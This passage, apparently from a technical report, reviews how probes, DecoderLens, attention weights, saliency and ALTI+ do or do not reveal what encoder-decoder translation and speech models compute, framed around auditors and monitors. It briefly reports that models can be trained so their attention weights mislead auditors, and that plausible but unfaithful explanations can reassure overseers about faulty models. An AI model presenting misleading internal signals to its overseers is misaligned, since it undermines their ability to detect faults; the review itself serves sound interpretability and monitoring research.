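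*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with a measure of effort. Suppose two people have the vectors but only one has the tags. The measure is the number of bits that person must send for the other to reconstruct the tags, including the bits needed to describe or train the probe. A probe that memorises thousands of words needs a long message even if its final accuracy is high. Voita and Titov report that, unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't require choosing the probe's size carefully.

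Control tasks have nonetheless remained standard. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the baseline, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a version on two decoder-only models.

How much a probe's selectivity matters depends on what the probe is for. An auditor who wants to know what the encoder computed needs a selective probe, but a monitor only needs the right answer, whether the encoder or the probe computed it. Memorisation is still a risk for a monitor, because a probe that has memorised tags for particular words will fail on words that weren't in its training data.

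### When the model ignores what the probe reads

Even a selective probe shows only that information is available. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a network's vectors contain only information useful for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task, and another on the same number of examples in mixed tenses. For one of their recurrent networks, a probe then identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy from the first version's vectors and 82.9% from the second's, compared with 50% for guessing.

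Most of the information about tense seems to have come from the word vectors, which the researchers had taken from an earlier system. When they started from random word vectors instead, the accuracy for the same type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A network can carry information through to its output vectors just because nothing in training removed it. This leads to false alarms for a monitor at H, because the encoder output for a news story about a poisoning will contain information about poison whether or not the decoder does anything harmful with it.

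To find out what a model uses, a researcher has to change something and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from a network's vectors and measured the damage. They trained a linear probe for the property and then deleted the part of each vector that the probe relied on. For a single direction w of length one, the new vector is

h′ = h − (w · h)w

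After this, w · h′ is zero, so the probe gets no information from h′. Another probe may still find the same property along other directions, so they kept training new probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

They applied this to BERT, a Transformer encoder that predicts words. BERT normally predicted 94.12% of words correctly when it could see them, but only 12.31% after they removed part-of-speech information. This removal deleted 585 of 768 directions, which would harm any model, so they also tried deleting 585 random directions, and accuracy fell to 56.47%. The difference between 56.47% and 12.31% is the evidence that BERT uses parts of speech.

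The result for phrase boundaries was different. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.12% accuracy, against 59.25% for always giving the more common answer. Yet deleting this information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion.

To remove grammatical relations between words, the method deleted 738 of the 768 directions. Deleting that many at random already lowered accuracy to 12.31%, so the further fall to 7.05% is weak evidence that BERT uses those relations. The main results also cover only the vectors just before BERT's prediction step, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

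An encoder-decoder should have an advantage in amnesic probing, because all the decoder's information about the source comes from H, where the deletion is made. But if an auditor deleted tense, the decoder might still infer it from a word like "yesterday", or recover it from patterns that linear probes miss.

### Probing faulty translations

Grammar is convenient to test, but overseers care more about whether they can tell from H that something is going wrong. In *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022) studied *hallucinations*, which are fluent translations that have little to do with the source. They trained an English-to-German Transformer on 4.5 million sentence pairs and tested it on TED talks, which differ from its training data. Their probe predicted each German word from the encoder's vectors, using the model's cross-attention to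 match English positions to German ones.

On the full test set, the probe predicted 39.0% of words correctly from the initial word vectors and 43.4% from the encoder output. On the hallucinated sentences, it predicted 28.6% and 31.5%. The gap was already 10.4 points before the encoder's first layer, and the six layers widened it by only 1.5 points. Yan and colleagues conclude that weak word vectors are closely connected with hallucination.

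The method for choosing hallucinations is a problem because it and the probe's score both depend on matching the human reference. A program flagged every translation that shared almost no words or word pairs with the reference. If the human translator had worked freely, the program would count an acceptable machine translation as a hallucination, and the probe would do badly on it for the same reason. The program flagged 652 of the 7,883 TED sentences and 679 of 2,000 film subtitles. Many of the flagged subtitles were probably short or loosely translated, since it is hard to believe that a third of all the subtitles were fabricated.

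Yan and colleagues' evidence about cross-attention is also weaker than it looks. Given the right preceding words, the top decoder layer predicted 68.0% of words on the full set and 55.3% on the hallucinated part, a gap of 12.7 points. Without cross-attention in that layer, the scores fell to 5.4% and 4.6%, a gap of 0.8 points. They take the smaller gap as a sign that cross-attention is the component most affected, but scores that low leave almost no room for a gap.

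The study shows that the flagged sentences differ on average from the rest, in H and even in the word vectors, but it doesn't establish that a monitor could use H to identify an individual bad translation. Decoder-only models also have word vectors, so most of the difference the study found would be available without an encoder-decoder interface.

### Using the decoder as the probe

Later work found a way to read an encoder without training a probe at all. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, take the vectors from an intermediate encoder layer and give them to the model's own decoder in place of H. The decoder then writes ordinary text. If Enc(x)ᵢ is the output of encoder layer i, and f is the rescaling that the model normally applies after the last layer, the method computes

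DecoderLens(x, i) = Dec(f(Enc(x)ᵢ))

For the last layer, this is just the model's normal output.

DecoderLens requires an encoder-decoder model, in which the decoder gets all its information about the input from one list of vectors. Every encoder layer produces a list of the same shape as H, so the decoder can accept any of them instead. A decoder-only model has no such list to swap. A related technique for those models converts intermediate vectors into predictions of the next token, whereas DecoderLens can produce a whole sentence.

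Langedijk and colleagues tried it on the translation model NLLB with a sentence about a man named Siminoff appearing on a shopping channel in late 2017. From the first encoder layer, the decoder wrote fluent French about television and taking a break in a conversation. From the fourth, it wrote that the television channel had been put up for sale. From the fifth, it wrote that Siminoff appeared on the channel, and from the eleventh it added that this was late in the year. With Whisper, the decoder produced no text from the first seven of 24 layers. For one recording about switching off gadgets "not in use", it wrote "not news" from layer 15 and did not fully correct this until layer 21.

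This lets an auditor see roughly where a mistake arose and whether later layers repaired it. Later layers can also make answers worse. When the team asked the question-answering model Flan-T5 for the capitals of 193 countries, using normal capitalization, some intermediate layers gave better answers than the final one. For Colombia, the 3-billion-parameter version answered correctly at layer 12, produced "Colombians are a very friendly people" at layer 16 and "Buenos Aires" at layer 19, and was right again at the final layer.

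As with SONAR, some of the text may come from what the decoder learned in training. In a small model that solved logic formulas, the decoder produced tidy, correctly ordered answers even when the researchers fed it random noise. When Flan-T5 names Bogotá, the decoder itself may have retrieved the name. Early layers may also store information in a form the decoder never learned to read, so an empty output doesn't mean the layer holds no information. The method is also slow. Reading all 24 layers requires generating 24 outputs, which is more practical for an audit than for monitoring every request.

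### What the interface contributed

For ordinary probing, the interface mostly gave researchers an obvious place to look. Probes work on any vector, including those in ELMo and BERT, which have no separate decoder. In translation models, the decoder was nearly as readable as the encoder, and grammatical information was often clearest in encoder layers below the one that forms H. There is also little sign that interfaces drew researchers to encoder-decoders, which Langedijk and colleagues described in 2023 as a "popular but understudied class of models".

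The interface helps more when an auditor wants to change what the decoder receives. DecoderLens depends on such changes, and amnesic probing could benefit from them. Both require running the decoder again after the change, so they suit an auditor with time to experiment. A monitor that reads H once per request gains little from the interface except a fixed place to probe.

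## The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output

A model computes attention weights as it runs, so they don't require the labelled examples and training run that a probe needs. The weights can be read as a measure of how much each input word mattered. For example, the grid that Bahdanau and colleagues plotted for "European Economic Area" looks like an explanation of the French word order. In 2019, several groups tested whether such readings are correct, and they disagreed about the results.

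### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is *plausible* if it makes sense to a person, and *faithful* if it reflects what caused the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) suggests testing faithfulness by removing the components ranked as important in an explanation and checking whether the model's performance drops in proportion to their supposed importance.

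Suppose a classifier labels a film review as negative, and its attention weights highlight the word "waste". The highlighted word is a plausible explanation for the label, but it is not a faithful one if the classifier would have given the same label without it. A faithful explanation of a bad decision may look absurd, which helps an auditor see the fault. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could reassure the auditor about a faulty model.

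### Different weights, same prediction

The dispute began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which tested attention on texts including film reviews, news, tweets about drug side effects and hospital records. In the main models, a recurrent network read each text in both directions and produced a state vector hₜ for each word. A single attention layer gave each vector a weight αₜ, and the classifier received only the weighted sum Σ αₜhₜ.

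In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used two such measures, the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, and the change in the output when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDB film reviews, attention and gradients had an average τ of 0.37, so they agreed on about 69% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. On posts about hockey and baseball, τ was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other.

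The recurrent network seems to cause much of the disagreement. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with an encoder that processes each word separately, τ on the film reviews rose to about 0.65. In a recurrent network, the state at "waste" also contains information from the surrounding words, so weight on that state is partly weight on those words too. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words add noise to τ, but the same noise would have affected the simpler encoder.

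They also reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, very different weights should change it. For each text, they searched for the weights that differed most from the model's own while moving the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They often found weights that differed almost as much as possible. In one negative film review, the model had given a high weight to "waste". The weights they found emphasized "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

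A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two words have the state vectors (1.0, 0.2) and (0.98, 0.22). Two opposite sets of weights give

0.9 × (1.0, 0.2) + 0.1 × (0.98, 0.22) = (0.998, 0.202)

0.1 × (1.0, 0.2) + 0.9 × (0.98, 0.22) = (0.982, 0.218)

A plot of the weights would make the first word look decisive in one case and the second word in the other, even though the classifier receives almost the same vector in both.

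Even when the states are very different, different sets of weights can produce the same prediction. A yes-or-no classifier reduces the mixture to one score, and the average IMDB review in the study has 179 words, with one weight per word. Keeping the score and the sum of the weights fixed imposes two conditions on the 179 weights, which leaves 177 independent ways to vary them.

Hospital patients whom the model classed as diabetic were an exception. Shuffling the attention weights for their records changed the output a great deal. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these records indicate diabetes almost by themselves, so the model needs them.

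### Removing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) gave attention an easier test. They asked only whether the weights identify the most important vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of which words those vectors represent. They used one dataset of questions sorted by topic and three of reviews, each with five or ten classes. Their main model assigned its final attention weights to whole sentences. They set one sentence's weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the classifier again.

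Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random sentence did. But for 84–90% of documents, depending on the collection, neither removal changed the predicted class. This may be partly because documents repeat information, as when a question about sport mentions sport in several sentences. Serrano and Smith were still surprised, because most documents had ten sentences or fewer.

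They then removed inputs one after another, starting with the highest attention weight, until the class changed. A good ranking of importance should need few removals. The attention order needed fewer than a random order but often more than ranking the weights by their gradients. In every model with an encoder, the documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. In models with no encoder to mix information between words, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which again suggests that mixing is a large part of the problem.

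### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights into a finished model, separately for each text, without showing that any trained attention layer would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one, so finding a second doesn't make the first false.

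"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests and applied them to yes-or-no classification. The simplest was to train a model with equal attention weights on every word. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A model that doesn't need its attention layer is a poor test of whether attention explains the model's output, so the paper dropped both datasets.

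Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights normally vary. The weights were similar each time on single sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset), but varied widely on records of patients without diabetes. That variation makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights less remarkable, but it also means an auditor could get a different explanation from each training run. The models may really have worked differently, but an auditor couldn't tell from the weights alone.

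For a third test, they gave the recurrent model's weights to a simple network that processes one word at a time. If the weights were arbitrary, they should be no help to it. The fourth test was to train a complete adversarial model that imitates the original's predictions but uses different weights. Its training minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term is the difference between the two models' predictions, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their weights. A larger λ puts more pressure on the weights to differ. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the adversarial model's weights to the simple network as well. Its F1 scores were:

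| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST sentences | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversarial weights were much less useful than the original ones, except on the anaemia dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something meaningful about which words matter. They also concede that the adversarial training worked. On IMDB, the adversarial model scored 0.905 and the original 0.902, even though their weights differed by 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69.

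The table is better evidence that the attention weights identify words useful for the task than that the original model relied on those words. The adversarial model for IMDB classified reviews as well as the original, even though its weights worked poorly in a network that had no access to context. Its recurrent encoder had probably moved information about the important words into the states that received high weights.

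Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) give some support to this reading in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They grouped the states by the rank of their attention weight within each text, estimated how much information each group carried about the model's output, and checked whether groups with more attention were more informative. The correlation averaged 0.80 for additive attention, the type that Bahdanau and colleagues introduced. It fell by only 0.02 to 0.09 with adversarial training like Wiegreffe and Pinter's. Two models can therefore have very different weights and still both give high weights to informative states.

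The average correlation was only 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention, the type used in Transformers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't trace the information back to the input words. Their measure also pools many texts, so it doesn't show whether the most heavily weighted state mattered in any particular text.

### Measuring importance directly

For Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, the dispute had neglected the question of what the explanation is for. If a developer wants to know which inputs mattered to a prediction, *saliency* methods are designed to measure that. One of them multiplies the gradient for each word by the word's input vector. For an output f and a word vector xᵢ, the score is

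∇_{xᵢ} f(x) · xᵢ

The gradient method estimates how much of the output a word contributes. Another method sets the word's vector to zero and measures how much the output changes. For a text of n words, that takes n + 1 runs of the model, while the gradient method takes one forward and one backward pass. Both methods cover the whole computation from input to output, whereas attention weights describe only one step, by which point the encoder may already have mixed information from different words.

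Attention weights take less compute to obtain than explanations that need a backward run, because the model already calculates them in its forward run. Bastings and Filippova think one backward run adds little compute, which seems right for an auditor. The added compute matters more for a monitor that checks each token of a long output, because it would need a backward run for every token.

Saliency also has problems. Deleting a word can produce text unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change because the text is odd rather than because the word is missing. A list of scores also shows little about how words combine, as in "not good". Bastings and Filippova present saliency as the better tool for this one purpose but still consider the role of attention worth studying.

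Pruthi and colleagues found in 2020 that developers can train a model so that its attention weights mislead auditors.

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) worked out mathematically how attention and saliency differ, for a classifier with one attention layer. With a single head, the gradient for the word at position t is

αₜW_vᵀW_ℓᵀ + (αₜ/√d) W_ℓ(vₜ − Σₛ αₛvₛ) W_kᵀq

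Here vₜ is the word's value, q is the query, W_v and W_k are the matrices that produce values and keys, and W_ℓ is the final layer. The weight αₜ multiplies both terms, which is why attention and gradients agree to some extent. The other factors can make a word's influence large, small or negative, even though αₜ is never negative.

For example, suppose the classifier gives "film" a weight of 0.7 and "dull" a weight of 0.3, and the final layer converts their values into scores of 0 and −2. The output is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6. All of it comes from "dull", although "film" received more than twice as much attention. Lopardo and colleagues find that LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words and fits a simple model to the results, also accounts for the final layer. A real Transformer has feed-forward networks and further layers that their classifier leaves out, and these put more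 computation between the weights and the output.

### Attention in large language models

A large language model has many attention heads in every layer, and the usual way to get a single score per word is to average their weights. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, show why this can fail. They gave Phi-3.5-mini a report on a football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. One head gave high weights to the lengths of his three field goals, while others gave high weights to seemingly unrelated words.

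They therefore learned a coefficient θ for each head, positive or negative, according to how well its weights predicted the effect of removing text. The score for a piece of text s is

score(s) = Σ θ_ℓh × (attention to s from head h in layer ℓ)

To fit the coefficients, they hid random parts of 2,000 examples, 32 times each, which took about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model. The scores then predicted the effect of removing text from new examples about as well as methods that test many removals on each example. Computing the scores took less than half the time of one run. Coefficients fitted to a general dataset worked about as well as coefficients fitted to the task.

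This is the strongest recent evidence that attention can help explain outputs. A large model's attention weights contain enough information to predict which text influenced an answer, but only after they are calibrated against the effects of actually removing text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that attention traced through all the layers agrees better with saliency than raw weights do, and that combining attention with gradients generally works better than using attention alone.

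Uncalibrated attention weights can still badly misrepresent how much each input influences the output. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a Transformer trained on a number theory problem, and estimates each input's influence by replacing activations and measuring the change in the output. The input at position 31 had the largest effect, yet it received less than 0.01 of the attention in the head reported. The input at position 11 was one of the two that received the most attention, but it was not among the ten with the largest effects.

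The evidence in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) is harder to interpret. Dangal and Shakya altered small decoder-only models to pay more attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%, but the models became no better overall at using earlier text. They conclude that such tokens contribute through what the model computes at their positions, not through the attention they receive. But the experiment tests whether extra attention helps, not whether the original weights identify causes. They also confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back.

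### Detecting errors without explaining them

A monitor may be able to use attention weights even if they don't explain the model's output, because it only needs a signal that tends to change when something goes wrong. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026), researchers gave ten language models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X was false, and measured the share of the last token's attention that went to the claim. On average, this share was higher when the model went on to answer incorrectly. The difference appeared in all ten models and was statistically significant in nine, even after the researchers adjusted for the length of the claim.

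The extra attention may have caused the errors, or both may have resulted from something earlier in the computation. A monitor could use the signal either way. But we can't tell from a difference in averages how many errors an alarm would catch, or how often it would go off for correct answers. The monitor's designer would have to measure both on labelled examples, and again after changing the model or the kind of prompt.

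### What carries over to cross-attention

Most of the experiments up to 2022 used classifiers with one attention layer. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argue that results from such classifiers don't generalise to translation. In a classifier that reads a single text, the score for each word depends only on that word's state, so attention acts like a filter that lets some states through more than others. In translation, the score also depends on what the decoder has written so far.

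When Vashishth and colleagues trained and ran a film-review classifier with equal attention weights, its accuracy fell by less than one point from 90.7%. The same change lowered the score of a recurrent model that translated image captions by 10.4 BLEU points from 31.3. When they trained the translation model normally and equalised the weights only afterwards, its score fell by 29.4 points. Shuffling the weights in a Transformer reduced performance most in cross-attention and at the decoder's first step.

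They also asked people whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. For film reviews, people said yes in 84% of cases with the original weights and 12% with shuffled ones. Shuffling lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 91% to 84%, so the classifier depended little on the weights that people found plausible. But on simple questions about a short story, shuffling reduced accuracy from 98% to 24%.

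These results show that a translation decoder depends on its cross-attention weights as a whole. They don't establish that the position with the highest weight mattered most, since shuffling would also ruin a translation if the decoder needed several positions with moderate weights.

Alternative weights should be harder to find in translation, because the decoder chooses among thousands of tokens instead of two classes. They should also be harder to find when the source is short. A head in the 2017 Transformer mixes value vectors of 64 numbers each. With three source words, two different sets of weights will almost always give different mixtures, though the difference may be tiny if the values are similar. Once the source has more than 65 tokens, some changes to the weights leave the mixture exactly the same, because keeping the 64 numbers and the sum of the weights fixed imposes only 65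 conditions.

Mixing is just as much a problem here, since a decoder that gives weight to the vector at "man" may be using information about "The". Lopardo and colleagues' point about values also applies, since a heavily weighted position can contribute almost nothing. Every decoder layer also has several cross-attention heads, and averaging them can hide the informative ones, as it did in Phi-3.5-mini.

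As with amnesic probing, the interface makes removal tests cleaner. An auditor can cut the decoder off from one vector by blocking cross-attention to its position in every decoder layer, although neighbouring vectors may hold some of the same content. Researchers have had to measure how closely cross-attention weights follow the source words, in both translation and speech recognition.

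## How much cross-attention weights reveal in translation and speech models

Translation allows a more direct test of attention weights than film reviews do, because bilingual readers can say which source words a translated word corresponds to. In the French translation of "The man sleeps", *homme* corresponds to "man" and *dort* to "sleeps". A set of these correspondences is called a *word alignment*. Programs from the era of statistical translation, such as fast_align and GIZA++, compute alignments automatically. If cross-attention weights show where the decoder gets each word, the highest weight should usually fall on the aligned source word.

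### Comparing the weights with word alignments

The usual score is the *alignment error rate* (AER). Human annotators mark some links as sure (the set S) and others as merely possible (the set P, which includes S). If A is the set of links a program proposes, and the bars count links, then

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

Suppose the annotators are sure that "L'" matches "The", *homme* matches "man" and *dort* matches "sleeps", and also accept "man" as a possible match for "L'". If the highest weights link both "L'" and *homme* to "man", and *dort* to "sleeps", two of the three proposed links are sure and all three are at least possible. The AER is 1 − (2 + 3)/(3 + 3), or about 17%, where 0% is a perfect score.

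*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) used a simpler measure, which was how often the source word with the highest weight was the one fast_align had chosen. For recurrent models, the two agreed in 72.5–78.0% of cases in five translation directions, including English to German, but in only 14.9% from German to English. In the paper's German-to-English example, all the weights seem to be one position off, although the model translated well. Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation. One possibility is that a recurrent encoder passes information about each word to its neighbours, so the decoder can learn to read a word from the vector next to it. A monitor that took each vector to stand for its own word would then usually name the wrong word, and the mistake would not show in the translations.

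*What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) compared the attention weights of two recurrent German-to-English models with human word alignments. One model computed its attention afresh for each word and had an alignment error rate of 60%. The other also took its previous attention into account and had an error rate of 37%, close to the 31% of GIZA++, a statistical word-alignment tool. The second model also translated better, scoring 25.8 BLEU on news from 2016, against 22.3 for the first.

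Ghader and Monz conclude that attention captures useful information beyond the alignment. On average, 54% of the attention fell on aligned words, rising to 68% when the model was writing a noun and falling to 49% when it was writing a verb. Yet the model predicted verbs more accurately than nouns. Much of the remaining attention for verbs went to adverbs, auxiliaries, subjects and objects, which a translator would also need to look at. The choice between "sleep" and "sleeps", for example, depends on the subject. The conclusion is plausible, though nouns may be harder to predict because there are more of them to choose from.

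Alignments can therefore test whether attention is plausible but not whether it is faithful. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) adds that nobody can collect correct values for the weights themselves, because people can't say whether a word should get 0.3 or 0.4.

### Why Transformers attend to the end of the sentence

Transformers do worse on this test. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) studied a six-layer German-to-English model. Even in the best decoder layer, the highest weights gave an alignment error rate of 47.7%. In about 60% of the errors, the highest weight fell on the source sentence's final punctuation mark or its end-of-sentence token.

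These tokens have little to do with the words the model was writing. The weights on the source must sum to one, so the decoder puts them on these tokens when the source doesn't help. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the model had learned to give one of the final tokens a value vector of almost zero length. When the decoder puts most of its weight there, cross-attention adds almost nothing to the residual stream, and the prediction depends mostly on what the decoder has already written. In one of five training runs, the model used the full stop for this purpose instead of the end marker.

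To check this, they added a little noise to the source words or to the earlier output words and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. In "I should like to begin by thanking", the model predicted "by" mainly from the earlier output, especially "begin", while also attending heavily to the final tokens. Across the test set, 49.1% of prepositions and similar words had more than half their attention on final tokens, compared with 4.5% of auxiliary verbs.

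Ferrando and Costa-jussà present evidence that attention weights help show when the decoder is relying on its own text. This doesn't establish that the weights identify which source word was responsible when the decoder isn't relying on its own text, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in their title, that attention weights "largely explain model predictions". The pattern may also be weaker in T5Gemma 2, whose merged softmax lets the decoder put weight directly on its own text.

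### Correcting for the length of the vectors

A high weight on a vector of almost zero length is an extreme case of a general problem. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of an attention head as

Σ αⱼ f(xⱼ),  f(x) = (xW_v + b_v)W_o

Here αⱼ is the weight on position j, and xⱼ is the encoder's vector at that position. The matrix W_v and the constant b_v turn this vector into a value, and W_o converts the value to the width of the residual stream, giving f(xⱼ). The head adds up the vectors αⱼf(xⱼ), so Kobayashi and colleagues measure each position's contribution by the length of its vector, ‖αⱼf(xⱼ)‖, instead of by αⱼ alone.

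Suppose two positions have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5. The contributions are

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

0.1 × 5 = 0.5

The position with a ninth of the weight contributes more than five times as much, so the ranking reverses.

Kobayashi and colleagues also found that different layers attend to different words at the same moment. When the decoder has just written "a" and is about to write "student", the early layers attend to the German word for "a" and the later layers to the German word for "student". They therefore scored the weights against both the word the decoder was about to write and the word it had just written. The table gives the best layer's AER in each case, including the result when Ferrando and Costa-jussà ignored the weights on final tokens.

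| Method | Word about to be written, AER % | Word just written, AER % |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Raw weights, final tokens ignored | 39.3 | 23.5 |
| Weight × length of vector | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| fast_align | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| GIZA++ | 21.0 | 21.0 |

With the correction, the weights for the word just written align better than fast_align does. But a monitor usually needs to explain the word about to appear, and the error rate for that word is still 41.4%. Ignoring the final tokens helps slightly more than correcting for length, which suggests that those tokens cause most of the problem. Scores from different studies aren't comparable, since GIZA++ had an AER of 31% in Ghader and Monz's study on the same 508 sentence pairs.

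Choosing the best layer also requires human alignments. Kobayashi and colleagues tried choosing the layer with the largest average contributions, which doesn't require them. This method selected the best layer for aligning the word just written, but for the word about to be written, it gave an alignment error rate (AER) of 83.0%.

### Tracing influence back to the source words

A vector's length doesn't reveal its direction, and two long vectors pointing opposite ways can cancel out. The correction also assigns influence to the encoder's vector at a position, which isn't the same as the word there. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems with a method called ALTI+, which also measures the influence of the decoder's earlier output.

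For each attention step, ALTI+ splits the resulting vector y into parts, one from each input position. If Tⱼ is the part from position j, its score is

max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − Tⱼ‖)

where the double bars now mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's numbers. A part close to the whole scores highly, and a part that points away from it scores zero, however long it is. Dividing the scores by their total turns them into shares that sum to one.

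The method multiplies the tables of shares from successive encoder layers to get each source word's share in each vector of H. In the decoder, it computes shares for the vectors of H and for the residual stream, which carries information from the earlier output past cross-attention. It then adds up the shares over all the routes by which each source word and each earlier output word can reach the top layer.

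For example, suppose a decoder with one layer is about to write *homme*. It takes 60% from the vector at "man" and 40% from the "L'" it has already written. If the vector at "man" is itself 70% "man", 20% "The" and 10% "sleeps", the final shares are

"man": 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

"The": 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

"sleeps": 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

"L'": 0.40

If "man" received all the cross-attention, a plot of the weights would show only "man".

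In the fifth of six decoder layers, the cross-attention shares had an alignment error rate (AER) of 38.8% against human alignments, better than the length correction. The bigger advantage of ALTI+ is that it measures how much the model relies on the source overall, which raw cross-attention weights do not. In one Spanish-to-English translation, the model relied on the earlier word "thanks" to produce "for", and on "Mr." to produce "Williams". A multilingual model relied much less on the source when it translated English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish.

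ALTI+ leaves out the decoder's feed-forward networks and the final step that turns the decoder's last vector into word probabilities. It can therefore estimate what contributed to that vector but not why the model chose one word over another. Ferrando and colleagues note that agreement with human alignments doesn't make an explanation faithful, so the lower AER supports the method only indirectly.

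### How far the encoder mixes words together

In *context mixing*, a vector at one position takes in information from other positions. Using ALTI+, Ferrando and colleagues estimated that 41% of the contribution to a vector in H came from the word at its own position in their six-layer German-to-English model. In the multilingual model, that share was more than 47%, even though the model had twelve encoder layers.

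In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) found much stronger mixing in BERT. They used gradients to measure how sensitive each vector was to each input word. The word at the same position accounted for a median of 30.6% of this sensitivity after the first layer and 10.7% after the twelfth. For 30% of the final vectors, some other word contributed more. The difference from the translation models could come from the models or from the measures, so neither 41% nor 10.7% is a firm estimate. But in both studies, most of the vector at position 5 comes from words other than word 5, so the attention weight on that position can't be read as the weight on that word.

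Even after mixing, a vector usually retains enough information to identify its original word. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from BERT's final vectors back to its input vectors and identified 93% of the words by finding the nearest match in the same text. The position is therefore a reasonable label for the vector, though the decoder may be using the vector for something other than that word.

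### When the decoder relies on its own text

Speech recognition offers a clear example of information that cross-attention weights miss. In French, *livre* ("book") and *livres* ("books") sound the same, but the articles *le* and *les* sound different, so a system that transcribes *les livres* has to take the plural from the article. In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 recordings with ambiguities like this one that the models had transcribed correctly. They then removed the article and measured how much each model's confidence in the ambiguous word fell.

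For the encoder-decoder model Whisper, silencing the article in the audio made little difference, but replacing it with an "unknown" token in the decoder's text greatly reduced the model's confidence. Encoder-only models have no decoder text to use, and silencing the audio sharply reduced their confidence.

The plural still reached Whisper's decoder through H, but earlier, when the decoder wrote *les*. By the time it wrote *livres*, it could get the plural from its own text. Someone who looked only at the cross-attention for *livres* would see little sign of the article. The encoder's vector for *livres* may still have contained the plural, since probes could read grammatical number from Whisper's encoder increasingly well in the higher layers. The decoder may have used its own text because it was the easier source.

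### Comparing cross-attention with saliency in speech models

Tests based on alignments and grammar check attention in cases where people already know what the model should use. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) instead compares cross-attention with saliency. Developers use cross-attention to estimate when each word in a recording was spoken, so errors in the weights can make these estimates wrong.

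The team tested three encoder-decoders on recordings from the European Parliament, about three hours in English and six in Italian. The base model had 125 million parameters and transcribed English. The small and large models had 474 million and 878 million parameters, and could transcribe English and Italian or translate between them.

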